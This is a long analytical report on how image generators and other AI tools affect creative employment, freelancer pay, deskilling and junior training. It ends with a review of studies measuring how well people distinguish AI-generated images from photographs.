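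Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Otis College lists the largest regional losses as 4,500 jobs each in creative goods and among independent artists and managers, 4,100 in fashion and 4,000 in new media. If those four of the nine sectors lost the most, the total could be no more than about 37,000. The list may omit film or another large sector by mistake. The split into equal halves needs checking before anyone relies on it.

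The more serious problem is that the industry effect could include AI's effect. If image generators eliminated the same share of design jobs in every state, the regional effect would be zero and the calculation would count all of the loss as an industry trend. In the example above, the result would be the same whether AI caused all of the 8,000 industry losses or none of them.

The industry effect was probably also more than half the loss. The national and industry effects totaled −57,000, and the national effect was positive because total US employment grew. If US employment grew by 3%, for example, the national effect would be about +25,000 and the industry effect about −82,000.

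Adler and Osman tested whether AI explains the half of the losses specific to California. They found that California did not do worst in the sectors most exposed to AI, as it should have if businesses in an expensive state had adopted AI sooner to save on wages. About 21% of California businesses used AI in late 2025, compared with 20% nationally, so there was also little difference in adoption to explain the gap. This is fairly good evidence that AI didn't cause the losses specific to California, though the test covered only nine sectors.

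### Growth in the most exposed occupations

To look for an effect beyond California, Adler and Osman used three published exposure scores, which estimate how many of an occupation's tasks AI could perform. Employment in the most exposed quarter of creative occupations grew faster than in the rest of the economy. Writers, software developers and artists gained jobs after ChatGPT's release, while actors and dancers, who are less exposed, lost them. Highly exposed occupations also continued to have two to three times as many job postings as the least exposed ones.

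This is evidence against a general collapse of creative work caused by AI. It doesn't rule out heavy job losses among designers, because growth in a large occupation can outweigh losses in a small one. Suppose the exposed group contains 900 software developers and 100 graphic designers. If the number of developers rises by 10% and the number of designers falls by 20%, the group still grows by 7%, from 1,000 to 1,070.

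Exposure scores are also a poor guide to the effects of image generators, because most measure what language models can do. The government's own categories share this weakness. In August 2026 the agency combined five sources to sort every occupation into low, moderate, high or very high exposure. It warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that most of the sources leave out image and video generation, and that the theoretical scores are based on what AI could do in mid-2023 or earlier. An illustrator whose work involves little text could therefore get a low score and still lose clients to an image generator.

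Even a perfectly accurate score would measure only what AI could do. TechInformed reports that web developers and customer service representatives are both among the 206 occupations in the very high category, but that the agency expects employment of web developers to grow by nearly 4% by 2035 and employment of customer service representatives to fall by 5%. Broady's analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, which used older automation scores, found that employment fell on average in occupations at high or moderate risk, but that some occupations in each risk group grew a lot and others shrank.

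The results differ when economists separate jobs that AI replaces from jobs that it assists. A Goldman Sachs analysis, reported by the Daily Herald, found that job openings fell below pre-pandemic levels in occupations highly exposed to replacement and fell more gradually in others. Adler and Osman's exposed quarter includes both kinds of occupation, so gains in one could cancel out losses in the other.

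Makridis (2026) reports a narrower comparison in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, a summary of a paper in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*. The study used difference-in-differences to compare more exposed artistic occupations with less exposed ones, before and after late 2022. It left out software developers, and one of its data sources included the self-employed. Makridis found no collapse in earnings. Some estimates showed weaker job growth in the more exposed occupations, but others didn't, and the uncertainty was large.

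That result is compatible with either no effect on employment or a moderate loss. Makridis also scored occupations by their exposure to language models, so those with low scores would be in the comparison group. If image generators hurt those occupations, AI's effect would look smaller than it was.

### Tasks replaced and time spent checking

Adler and Osman's interviews give a better idea of what happens inside a studio. They spoke to more than 20 creative professionals in California, mostly for 45 to 90 minutes each, between late 2025 and early 2026. They chose people working in post-production, visual effects, animation, motion graphics and software because entertainment and technology provide nearly half of the state's creative jobs. They did not choose graphic design, illustration or photography, the trades that compete most directly with image generators.

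No interviewee said AI had replaced an entire role. It did best on tedious tasks with a clear right answer, such as removing a stunt performer's safety wire from a shot or cutting a moving figure out of its background. People usually still did the tasks that required style or judgement. Developers reported that AI now drafts most of their code, but they still had to decide what to build and keep the code maintainable.

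AI also created work, because people had to review and correct everything it produced. Adler and Osman call the time spent on this an "automation tax". The owner of a visual effects company described a television production where 15 artists were "fixing the AI", and their wages cancelled out the savings from using it.

An automation tax can protect jobs for a while, but it falls as the systems improve, which Adler and Osman expect. The interviews predate ChatGPT Images 2.0 and the November models, which can plan a layout before drawing it. Otis College also calls the gap between likely and intended output a basic feature of AI models that better models won't fix. That seems too strong, since closer control over edits has already narrowed the gap for still images.

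One interview fits badly with the study's finding that AI replaces "tasks, not workers". A video editor lost the budget for an assistant and was told about the great tools available instead. Software didn't replace a whole role in one step, but the editor now uses it to do the work of two people. If AI takes over half the tasks in each of two jobs, an employer may combine the remaining tasks into one job.

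The researchers interviewed people about their current work, so they could also have missed people who had already lost their jobs. Some of those still working hide their use of AI, as another editor did for fear of seeming expendable. Surveys that ask managers whether their company uses AI may therefore underestimate its use.

The share of businesses using AI was 46% in publishing, 43% in film and sound recording, and 41% in broadcasting. Otis College describes adoption as limited because only about one business in five uses AI overall. These figures cover any use, including billing and email, so they don't measure how much creative work AI does. One art director's game studio doesn't use AI at all, partly because players object to it.

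### How much of California's loss AI could explain

The study's headline finding, that AI "isn't responsible" for the shrinking creative economy, is not well supported. The study has good support for its two more cautious versions of this conclusion, that there is little evidence of mass dislocation and that the downturn is "not primarily" the result of AI.

Film, television and sound now make up 19% of the state's creative jobs, or about 139,000. The sector has shrunk by 29.6%, which implies that it had about 198,000 jobs before and accounts for roughly half of the 114,000 lost jobs. In 2023, when film workers were already losing work, AI could not yet make usable television drama.

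California has too few graphic designers for their job losses to change the total much. The TradeColleges.org page lists 28,310 in the state. If image generators had eliminated one design job in five, there would originally have been about 35,400 jobs, and the loss would be about 7,100, or 6% of the 114,000. That would be a severe loss for designers, but Adler and Osman could still be right that AI was not the main cause of the state's losses.

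### Interest rates, advertising and pandemic hiring

Higher interest rates and the fading pandemic boom may have reduced freelance orders, and they also affected employers. The Federal Reserve raised rates from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023. According to InternetUA's *Зникло понад 200 тисяч робочих місць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on Politano's analysis, the US technology sector added nearly 300,000 jobs in 2022 before entering a long slump. Companies that overhired would have dismissed some designers even without image generators.

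Cloud Y (2026), in *ChatGPT and Tech Jobs*, likewise argues that payroll data for the information sector don't fit the popular claim that ChatGPT caused its job losses. In film, the streaming slump explains most of the early decline better than AI does, and the 2023 actors' and writers' strikes stopped production for months. Other expensive centres declined too. New York has lost a quarter of its film jobs, according to Gioino (2026), in *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout*.

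Advertising matters more to graphic designers. Mediabistro, a jobs site for media workers, reports that US employment in advertising, public relations and related services fell by 54,000, or 9.9%, in the year to May 2025. Otis College attributes the sector's troubles to mergers between agencies and to the move from television and print to shorter, cheaper digital formats.

But the slump in advertising may itself be partly due to AI. An agency may merge with a rival because its clients now generate their own banners, and a client may choose cheap digital formats partly because generators can produce the images. Attributing every lost advertising job to mergers would then hide AI's effect, though blaming AI for all of them would exaggerate it.

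Interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring explain the first job losses better than the latest ones. Politano found that losses had accelerated in recent months, almost four years after the technology boom ended. Over those years, image generators became able to spell words correctly, edit part of a picture without changing the rest, and produce consistent sets of images. A growing effect from AI would fit this timing, but film and publishing account for so much of the total that it can't show whether AI is reducing design jobs.

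Richard Florida, the urbanist who popularised the term "creative class", told Fortune that AI both enhances work and eliminates it. Gioino reports that he expects it to eliminate mainly "grind-out jobs". His prediction is plausible for design, where AI is best at repetitive execution, but it is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement.

### Layoffs and freelancers

Layoff announcements are not very helpful for measuring AI's effect on design jobs. Entertainment and media companies cut more than 17,000 jobs in 2025, 18% more than the year before, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Mediabistro cites. Those totals don't count designers separately or show whether image generators caused the cuts.

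Employers may overstate or understate AI's role in job cuts. A company that wants to impress investors may credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway. A publisher may not disclose its use of AI because its readers object, or because it fears losing copyright in its illustrations. No one appears to have published a reliable count of layoffs caused by image generators.

The effect on freelancers is even harder to measure. Adler and Osman's figure of 114,000 comes from unemployment insurance records, which omit most freelancers. Their comparison of exposed occupations uses a household survey that includes the self-employed, but a freelancer who loses half their clients still counts as employed. The losses that researchers found on freelance sites in 2022 and 2023 would barely show up in either source.

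Payroll records can also exaggerate a loss. If a magazine dismisses a staff designer and hires the same person back as a contractor, payroll employment falls by one while the work continues. Something like this may be happening in New York. Frishberg (2026), in *NYC’s creative workers are increasingly self-employed, report says*, reports that the number of self-employed creative workers in the city has grown by 12% since 2019, and that they now make up 16.1% of its creative workers. Over the same period, employment in the city's creative industries fell by about 6%. The contractors may have less work and no health insurance, but that is different from their work disappearing.

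### Data that would settle the cause

Researchers could answer much of the question with payroll companies' records, which show each worker's job title, age and employer every month. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used such records in 2025 and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Their best-known examples were software developers and customer service staff. There seems to be no comparable study of designers by age. Adobe counted an 8% rise in US job postings for creative professionals between September 2025 and April 2026, but postings are a weak substitute for payroll records because they don't show how many people left.

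The most useful study would compare employers that adopted image generators early with similar employers that adopted them late. It would also follow other office staff at the same companies, to remove the effect of general cuts:

effect = (designers' change − other staff's change, early adopters) − (designers' change − other staff's change, late adopters)

Suppose that early adopters cut designers by 12% and other office staff by 4%, while late adopters cut them by 5% and 3%. Designer jobs then fell by 8 percentage points more than other office jobs at early adopters and 2 points more at late adopters, so the estimated effect of the generators is a 6-point loss in designer jobs. The effects of interest rates or a weak advertising market would largely cancel out if they were similar for both groups of companies. The estimate would still be wrong if companies adopted generators because they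 had already decided to cut designers.

The same study would also need data on each company's spending on outside designers, since many employers would stop hiring freelancers before they dismissed staff. Tax records could show whether those freelancers found other clients, took jobs elsewhere or left design.

In February 2026, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis stopped producing its account of the arts and culture economy, which covered more than 4% of US economic activity, according to *Why Did the US Stop Tracking Its Trillion-Dollar Creative Economy?* (Córdova, 2026). The account could not have isolated the effect of image generators, but without it researchers will find it harder to tell whether design is producing more with fewer people or shrinking.

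## Skills, pay and entry into the profession

A designer's work can change even when their job and clients stay the same. Employment totals don't show these changes, so most of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews, and the results depend heavily on whom the researchers asked.

### Selecting, correcting and redoing

Some clients who used to describe what they wanted now send a generated picture of it. The owner of Field & Flour might email a generated logo and ask a designer to "tidy it up". The designer still has to redraw the shapes, check that no rival has a similar logo and find out what the owner likes about the picture. This can take as long as starting from scratch, but the owner may think most of the work is done.

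*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of 378 visual artists, including illustrators, graphic designers and tattoo artists. About 45% came across generated images in their practice every day, although 88% never used an image generator for work. One 3D artist who avoids the generators described having to "springboard off" pictures that clients had generated.

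Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* (2026) reports that designers who use AI mostly use it at the beginning of a job, for brainstorming, and at the end, for finishing. Among US photography professionals, 58% make substantial use of it to remove background distractions, and half use it to combine pictures. Adobe concludes that the work in between, such as choosing among options and talking to clients, has expanded. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges that it didn't measure how designers spend their time.

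Adobe reports, based on interviews, that deadlines for pitches, the proposals agencies make to win a client, are shrinking from weeks to days. Its example is a film director who has two or three days to prepare a pitch. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 33% of artists said that clients or bosses expected faster work, and 65% had noticed no change. Only 15% of the artists ever used generative AI for work, so at least half of those expected to work faster did not use it.

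### How a small job loses its price

Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers who find clients on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr. One of them, a former graphic designer, said local freelancers had an informal rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but it had collapsed and people were charging $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced freelancers who underbid the others, then template sites such as Canva, and AI.

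A client doesn't have to use a generator to get a lower price. Another freelancer told Hasan that when she asks clients why they offer so little, they reply that they could do the job with AI. The theatre from the earlier example shows how this works. A commissioned poster brings it $500, while a generated one brings $350 and costs $20, so the theatre can make $330 without a designer. The most it should pay for the commissioned poster is therefore

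500 − (350 − 20) = $170

The designer used to charge $300 and can now keep the client only by charging less than $170. If the theatre's manager wrongly believes that the generated poster would bring in $450, the limit falls to $70. Designers can therefore lose income because of clients' false beliefs about AI.

Freelancers who adopt the generators can end up in what Hasan calls an "adoption bind". Suppose a designer charges $50 for a logo that takes five hours, or $10 an hour. With a generator, the logo takes one hour, and the designer earns $50 an hour until competitors use the same tool and cut their prices. If the price falls to $10, the designer is back at $10 an hour and needs five times as many clients to earn the same income. A designer who refuses the generator has to compete with those prices while still spending five hours on each logo.

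Of the 30 interviewees, 21 used generative AI in their work and 16 said it was replacing freelance work, including 13 who used it themselves. Among the 11 who worked in design and media, ten used it and seven said it was replacing freelance work, including six who used it themselves. Most of those who said AI was replacing work thought it would mainly affect someone else, such as beginners, people who did basic tasks or people in another field.

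The interviews show how a price can fall, but not how often this happens or how much of the fall is due to AI. Hasan recruited participants through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups, and 25 of them were students. Only three described pressure on prices directly, and none said their own use of AI had lowered what they charged. Their explanations of clients' behaviour are second-hand. Hasan presents the bind as a proposition to test and suggests tracking what clients offer over time for the same kind of task.

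Prices at agencies seem to have changed less. D&AD (2026), a non-profit that runs design and advertising awards, drew on the views of 197 creative leaders for its AI & Creativity report. Shutterstock Studios, part of a company that sells stock and generated images, sponsored it. According to D&AD, seven in ten agencies still charge the same although they finish jobs sooner with AI, and clients have received the benefit.

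That conclusion depends on how an agency charges. If it charges a fixed $3,000 and finishes in 20 hours instead of 30, it earns $150 an hour instead of $100 and keeps the whole gain. If it bills $100 an hour, its income from the job falls from $3,000 to $2,000. Under a fixed fee, the client also gains if it now expects three extra versions for the same money.

### Surveys of income

In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 54% of the artists said that generative AI had reduced their income, and 43% were neutral. Three-quarters said it had made their jobs or supply of clients less secure. A few had benefited because their customers wanted work made by hand, and some clients, particularly in publishing, forbid AI. One artist who avoids AI had taken on the extra work of recording the creation of most pieces, as proof against false accusations of using it.

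These artists don't represent the whole profession, as the researchers acknowledge. Most came through social media, the invitation said the survey was about AI's effects on the workplace, and 99% of the artists disliked generative AI. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports nearly the opposite pattern of use from a survey of 1,033 creatives run by Envato, a marketplace that sells AI tools. In that survey, 58% used AI every day and more than half didn't tell their clients. Only one in four respondents reported any financial benefit, and this result is more credible because Envato had a commercial interest in a higher figure.

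Professional associations report widespread losses of work. In a survey by the UK's Association of Photographers, 58% of respondents said they had lost work to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Only about 600 of the association's 3,000 members answered, so the share of all members could be anywhere from about 12%, if none of the others had lost work, to about 92%, if all of them had. Respondents' income had still risen by 10% in a year. A photographer can lose a catalogue job to AI and earn more from other clients, so "lost work" doesn't necessarily mean lower earnings.

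In January, the Association of Illustrators and four other bodies for creative workers published *Brave New World?*, a report with evidence from more than 10,000 creators. According to The Independent, nearly a third of the illustrators had lost commissions or had projects cancelled because of AI. In July, the association asked for more evidence in *AI and the Future of Illustration*. Its introduction lists reduced fees, shorter deadlines and AI-generated images in briefs before people give their answers, which may prompt them to report those problems.

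A Japanese survey found much smaller losses. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that about 12% of manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers had lost income to AI over a year, including 2.7% who lost more than half. Those affected described shorter deadlines and lower fees.

Some designers and illustrators are clearly earning less because of image generators. The share could be anywhere from about a tenth to more than half, since none of the surveys used a random sample of the profession.

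### Adobe's more optimistic account

Adobe describes its findings as evidence of "redistribution rather than replacement". The company makes Photoshop and sells an image generator, so it benefits if designers believe AI helps their careers. It discloses its methods in unusual detail, but those details weaken its main results.

In Adobe's comparison, job postings for US creative professionals rose by 8%, from about 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026. But the September postings came from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, and the April ones came from the data company Revelio Labs, because Indeed had changed its policy. Two sources could easily differ by 8% in the same month, and hiring also varies between autumn and spring. A wider count that included other jobs requiring creative software fell from about 28,000 to 25,000. Adobe interprets this as a return to dedicated creative roles,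 but the change of source could also explain it.

The same problem affects Adobe's finding that the share of postings asking for AI skills rose from 10% to 15%. But the April figure on its own still means that 85% of the postings did not explicitly ask for such skills.

Adobe also reports that 84.8% of US creative professionals feel positive about AI, but that figure comes from a question about brainstorming, the task that scored highest in the survey. The survey included 403 US professionals and didn't name Adobe as the sponsor, which makes flattering answers less likely. In the same research, 46% of the US professionals and 51% of the British ones were likely to call AI a threat to their profession. A designer may like using AI to generate ideas quickly and still worry that clients can do the same.

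The interviews partly support the claim that image generators are replacing designers. Several interviewees were making fewer social media posts because clients now generate their own. Other clients restricted AI for important work. One art director could use generated people in mock-ups but not in the final advertisement. Beginners probably lose most when clients generate their own designs, because beginners depend more on small commissions.

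### Two forms of deskilling

Deskilling is the loss of skill, or of the market value of skill, when a machine takes over the practice that built it. For example, a retoucher who spent years learning to cut out a model's hair from a busy background may become slow and clumsy at it after software has done the task for three years. Practice could reverse that loss. But a colleague who has practised every week and is as good as ever may still find that nobody will pay for the work, and more practice won't restore the skill's market value.

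Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that freelancers lose both income and design practice. Clients generate a draft and hire a freelancer to check and correct it, for less than they used to pay for original work. Freelancers spend their days correcting errors instead of designing, and the low pay leaves them little time to learn anything else. When the systems improve, the correction work disappears too, and freelancers have lost their old skills without gaining new ones.

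This position paper draws on continuing interviews with freelancers but doesn't report how many took part. Its detailed cases are translation and programming. Many translators who used to write the whole text now correct machine translations at lower rates. Rajpal points out that correcting a fluent but wrong sentence can take more care than translating the original from scratch. The paper also cites experiments in which people paid less for AI-assisted work of the same quality because they thought it had taken less effort.

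The comparison with translation only partly fits design. A client who can't read Japanese can't judge a Japanese translation, but anyone can see that a generated mascot has three ears. Clients may fix visible faults themselves with another prompt and need a designer only for faults they can't see.

Hasan's interviews and the income surveys provide some evidence that design skills are losing market value. The evidence that designers are becoming less skilled is much weaker. DIGIT Lab's *Four in five designers 81 percent say AI dulls creativity* (2026) reports what designers in a UK survey believed, not a measured loss of ability. Nobody appears to have tested how well designers work without AI before and after a few years of using it.

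Losing a skill matters when designers need it to check an image generator's work. Someone who has never set a page of type, by hand or on a screen, may not notice uneven spacing in a generated page. Other skills can be lost without harm. Designers once cut out columns of type and pasted them onto boards, and hardly any designers today need to know how.

Freelancers also have to learn replacement skills without an employer's help. *Upskilling with Generative AI* (Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20 of them. Many used AI to plan their learning, but found its advice generic and had to verify it. They chose skills that would bring in work immediately over ones that would help in the long run, and they had no credible way to show clients what they had learned. Only five of the 71 worked in design or other creative fields, so the study is better evidence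 about freelancers in general than about designers.

### Junior work as training

New designers have traditionally started with dull tasks, such as resizing banners, trying out layouts and removing backgrounds. This work gave studios cheap labour and taught juniors to see why one layout worked better than another. Image generators are good at many of these tasks. In its report, D&AD argues that "the repetition was the curriculum" (quoted in Creative Boom's *D&AD has a stark message for creatives*, 2026) and that removing the tasks also removes the training.

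If studios hired fewer junior designers, the resulting shortage of senior designers would take years to appear. Suppose 100 senior designers leave a country's studios each year, and one junior in four eventually becomes a senior. The studios need to hire 400 juniors a year to replace those who leave. If they hire only 300, they will be short of 25 seniors a year, starting when the first of these smaller groups is ready for promotion, perhaps six years later.

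Each studio has a reason to let this happen. Training a junior costs money now, and a rival may hire them as soon as they become useful. A studio that stops training can save that money and recruit designers trained elsewhere, but this doesn't work if every studio stops.

British advertising agencies are employing fewer young people. The annual census by IPA (2026), the agencies' trade body, found that the number of employees aged 25 or under fell by 19.2% in the year to September 2025, from 3,632 to 2,936, while total staff fell by 6.8%. Young people's share of the workforce fell from 13.6% to 11.8%, not by 19.2% as Creative Boom reports. Creative and other non-media agencies cut 14.3% of their staff, but even if every young employee had worked there, cuts at that rate would have left about 3,110 of them, more than the census counted. The share of agencies employing trainees or apprentices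 fell from 56% to 43%.

AI's part in this is less certain. Only 8% of the agencies said they had cut staff directly because of AI, although 24% expected to do so within a year. An agency that doesn't replace a junior who leaves may not count that as a cut. But the decline in entry-level work started long before image generators. Marcomm News' *The Creative Industry is losing its Juniors* reports that research by Lancaster University's Work Foundation found a 49% fall in UK starter vacancies over the past decade.

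Studio heads disagree about why junior hiring has slowed. In Creative Bloq's *Are junior creative roles really disappearing?* (2026), Tyler Berry of the design agency YeahNice blames the economy more than AI. Jeff Bowerman of the agency Dept says Dept has slowed junior hiring because work now moves so fast that new staff must be useful immediately, and juniors take time to train. If AI contributes to that pace, it can reduce the number of junior jobs even if it does none of a junior's tasks.

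Employers outside advertising are more optimistic. Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* reports that 53% of employers expected entry-level hiring to stay at similar levels over the next three years and 27% expected it to increase. Employers also said that market conditions and budgets affected entry-level hiring more than AI did.

The usual reply to D&AD's argument is that juniors can learn by directing the generators. A junior who compares forty generated layouts with an art director in one afternoon might learn more about visual hierarchy than one who spends the week making two layouts. IPA's *Supercharging young talent in the AI age* goes further, saying that AI can compress years of learning into months. It gives no measurements for this claim, and several of the agency managers it quotes are worried. Richard Bradford of the advertising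 group dentsu considers lost opportunities to learn a bigger risk than lost jobs.

A junior designer who generates forty layouts with AI in an afternoon needs an art director to explain why most of them are bad. If the studio uses AI to work faster and the art director has no time to do this, the junior only learns to produce layouts. Studies in other jobs have found that AI helps beginners most, but they measured work done with the tool, so they don't show what beginners could do or judge without it.

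There is also little sign that juniors in advertising were learning this way in 2025. The Advertising Association's *AI and Employment in Advertising* reports that, in a voluntary survey of 14,241 UK employees, junior staff were the least likely to use generative AI regularly. Some of these juniors were runners and assistants, whose work is physical. People in creative, design and studio roles were among the most worried that AI would take over their jobs completely.

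A shortage of senior designers is not inevitable. One of Hasan's interviewees, a web developer, said that a senior graphic designer can now do the work of four people. If that is even partly true, studios will need fewer seniors and could hire fewer juniors without running short of seniors later. Beginners would then find it even harder to get a job.

May (2026) reports in *D&AD* on the organisation's November survey of 3,444 students and recent graduates in 88 countries and territories. Although 73% felt prepared for the industry, 43% said the role they had trained for only partly existed in the form they expected. Only 14% were very clear about what an agency job involves day to day.

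### Payment for training data

Designers have been paid very little for the pictures used to train image generators. Those who sell through stock libraries have received the most. Adobe has paid bonuses since 2023 to contributors whose stock pictures trained its Firefly generator, and Shutterstock shares some of its licensing income through a contributor fund. Illustrators whose work developers copied from public websites usually get nothing.

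No court so far appears to have ordered the developer of an image generator to pay designers for training on their work. Three American artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and another company in January 2023, and in August 2024 a judge allowed their main copyright claims to continue. In Britain, the photo agency Getty Images mostly lost its case against Stability AI in November 2025. It had dropped its central claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in the UK, and it won only a narrow trademark point.

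Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* reports that the British associations want developers to ask for consent and pay for licences. But many of their members don't want to sell licences. In the survey that PetaPixel describes, 98% of photographers wanted compensation for the use of their work, but 90% would not license their images for training.

Licence fees would also be a poor replacement for lost commissions, because training uses so many pictures. If a developer divided $100 million equally among a billion pictures, an illustrator with 500 of them would get $50.

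## Whether people can tell generated images from photographs

Design benchmarks and preference votes don't measure how easily a generated image deceives people. Viewers can judge a concert poster superb without mistaking it for a photograph, and a crude picture of a restaurant receipt may still fool a clerk who looks at it for two seconds before approving the expense. To measure deception, researchers show people a mixture of photographs and generated images and ask which are which.

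In studies of whether people can tell generated images from photographs, accuracy ranges from 54%, barely better than chance, to 85%. The studies used different generators, but they also differed in the pictures shown, the participants and how much practice participants got, and these differences seem to matter at least as much.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A viewer who answers "AI" to every picture identifies every generated image but scores only 50% when half the pictures are real. Psychologists therefore separate sensitivity, which is how well a viewer tells real from generated images, from response bias, which is how much the viewer favors one answer. Both depend on the hit rate, which is the share of generated images that the viewer calls AI, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of real photographs that the viewer calls AI.

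d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here d′ ("d-prime") measures sensitivity and c measures bias. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(85%) is about 1.04 and z(15%) is about −1.04. A viewer who catches 85% of fakes and wrongly suspects 15% of real pictures has a d′ of 1.04 − (−1.04), or about 2.1, and a c of 0. A viewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell fakes from real pictures.

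A more suspicious viewer might catch 97% of the fakes but also call 41% of the real pictures fake. That gives a d′ of 1.88 − (−0.23), which is again about 2.1, and a c of about −0.8. The two viewers are equally good at telling the pictures apart, but on an even mixture of real and fake pictures the second is right 78% of the time, compared with 85% for the first.

### Why one study found 54% and another 85%

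In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 people play a total of 233 rounds of a web game, with 20 pictures in each round. The 120 pictures showed men and women in ordinary scenes, such as a man walking through an airport. Pavão took the real pictures from a large web collection and used their captions as prompts for Midjourney v7, a generator from spring 2025. Players classified 53.8% of the pictures correctly. They recognised 52% of the generated images and mistook 44% of the real ones for generated, which gives a d′ of about 0.2, where 0 means no ability to tell the two apart.

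The large portrait study, Kim and Kim's *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), found a very different result, with an average accuracy of 85.2%. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 adults each judged 20 portraits from a pool of 70 Flickr photographs and two generated counterparts of each photograph, one by ChatGPT-4o and one by Google's Imagen 3. A later analysis of the same data found that people recognized 80.4% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 88.9% of the Imagen 3 portraits as generated.

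The age of the generators explains little of this gap. ChatGPT-4o's image generator came out within weeks of Midjourney v7, and Imagen 3 dates from 2024. All three are old by the standards of late 2026, so neither percentage measures how well people can tell the newest generated images from photographs.

Image selection is a better explanation. Pavão ran each prompt several times and picked the most realistic results by hand, reasonably arguing that people who post fakes online do the same. The choice of pictures can change average accuracy a lot, since the share of players who judged a picture correctly ranged from 26% for the most deceptive one to 87% for the easiest.

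The subject of the image probably mattered too. A close-up portrait shows more skin and hair texture than a figure in the middle of an airport, and on phones, participants who said they looked at texture were about 4 percentage points more accurate than otherwise similar participants. Kim and Kim also started participants with four practice portraits and told them whether they had judged each one correctly, so everyone had seen what at least some of the fakes looked like.

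Both studies recruited volunteers online, and neither sample resembles the general public. More than three-quarters of the people in the portrait study were in their twenties and thirties, and those groups got about 88% right. People in their sixties got 66%. If the study had included equal numbers from each decade of age, the average would have been about 79%. Age mattered more on phones, where accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points per year of age, than on computers, where it fell by 0.2.

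No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is a matter of judgement. Hand-picking the fakes and giving people practice seem to matter most. The 54% is a fair estimate for a convincing, carefully selected fake, and the 85% for a typical mid-2025 portrait shown to a fairly young viewer who has been warned.

### Newer faces are not always harder

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Each person saw fakes from only one generator. Before any training, people who judged one picture at a time were right about 57% of the time for StyleGAN2 (2020), a face generator, 78% for the generator in GPT-5 (2025), and 89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024).

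Guo and colleagues attribute this to the different faults each system leaves. StyleGAN makes small, local errors, such as hair that merges into the skin, while the newer systems give the whole face a polished, idealised look that untrained people notice.

Another possible explanation is that people were partly distinguishing between two styles of portrait. The real photographs came from the same Flickr collection that Kim and Kim used. StyleGAN was trained on that collection to generate faces, so its fakes share the framing and lighting of the real pictures. GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion produce images in their own style unless the prompt asks for something else. Someone could remove much of that clue by asking a current generator for a badly lit holiday snapshot.

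### Photographs of damage, and the generators of late 2025

Most disputes depend on pictures of objects rather than faces. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in small claims, showing things such as dented cars, spoiled food, broken screens and receipts. A language model described each photograph, including any poor lighting or clumsy framing, and six image generators made new pictures from the description. The researchers did not select the best results.

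In this test, 136 people without forensic training were right 64.8% of the time. Detection varied widely by generator. People identified 93% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus and 83% of those from Tencent's Hunyuan-Image-3.0, but only 52.5% from GPT-Image-1.5, 51.0% from FLUX.2 max and 48.5% from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro).

People could tell Nano Banana Pro images from real photographs, but only very weakly. They called 48.5% of the generated images fake, compared with 35.8% of the real photographs, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.3. Tan and colleagues describe the two lowest results as indistinguishable from chance. That is slightly too pessimistic because it compares them with 50%, when people who saw no difference would have called about 35.8% of the generated images fake.

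| Study | Generated images caught | Real pictures wrongly suspected | d′ from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | 52% | 44% | 0.2 |
| Tan and colleagues | 65% | 36% | 0.8 |
| Kim and Kim | 85% | 14% | 2.1 |

The errors also depended on what the picture showed. People wrongly rejected 51.3% of real receipts, more than in any other category. They missed only 29% of generated receipts, compared with 43% of generated images of broken electronics. Judging receipts by eye may therefore harm honest claimants more than cheats. Participants had some idea of when to trust their judgment, since they were right 82% of the time when they felt completely certain.

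Few tests cover the generators of 2026. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports for the research organisation Epoch AI that US adults correctly identify about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% from models released since 2025. The decline is probably real. Whether 54% is better than guessing depends on how often the same people mistake real photographs for generated ones.

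People may already be unable to tell some generated video from real video. In *DF26* (2026), participants called real clips fake 24% of the time and clips from one generator fake at about the same rate. The generated clips started from the first frames of the same real videos, so the comparison is close. For still images, the nearest equivalent is Everypixel's blind test, in which professionals found GPT Image 2 about as plausible as real photographs, but they were choosing the better picture, not looking for fakes. There seems to be no controlled test of ordinary viewers on stills from GPT Image 2 alone or from the November 2026 models. Given the trend, ordinary viewers would probably do worse on those stills than participants did in any of the portrait studies.

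### Training viewers

Guo and colleagues compared two kinds of training. In the general training, people watched a five-minute video on the faults of all five generators and answered ten practice questions. In the specific training, they watched a shorter video about the one generator they would be tested on. Accuracy on single GPT-5 portraits rose from 82% to 94% after the specific training but hardly changed after the general training (75.1% to 75.7%). On Stable Diffusion 3.5, general training reduced accuracy from 88% to 81% because people began to suspect that more of the real photographs were generated.

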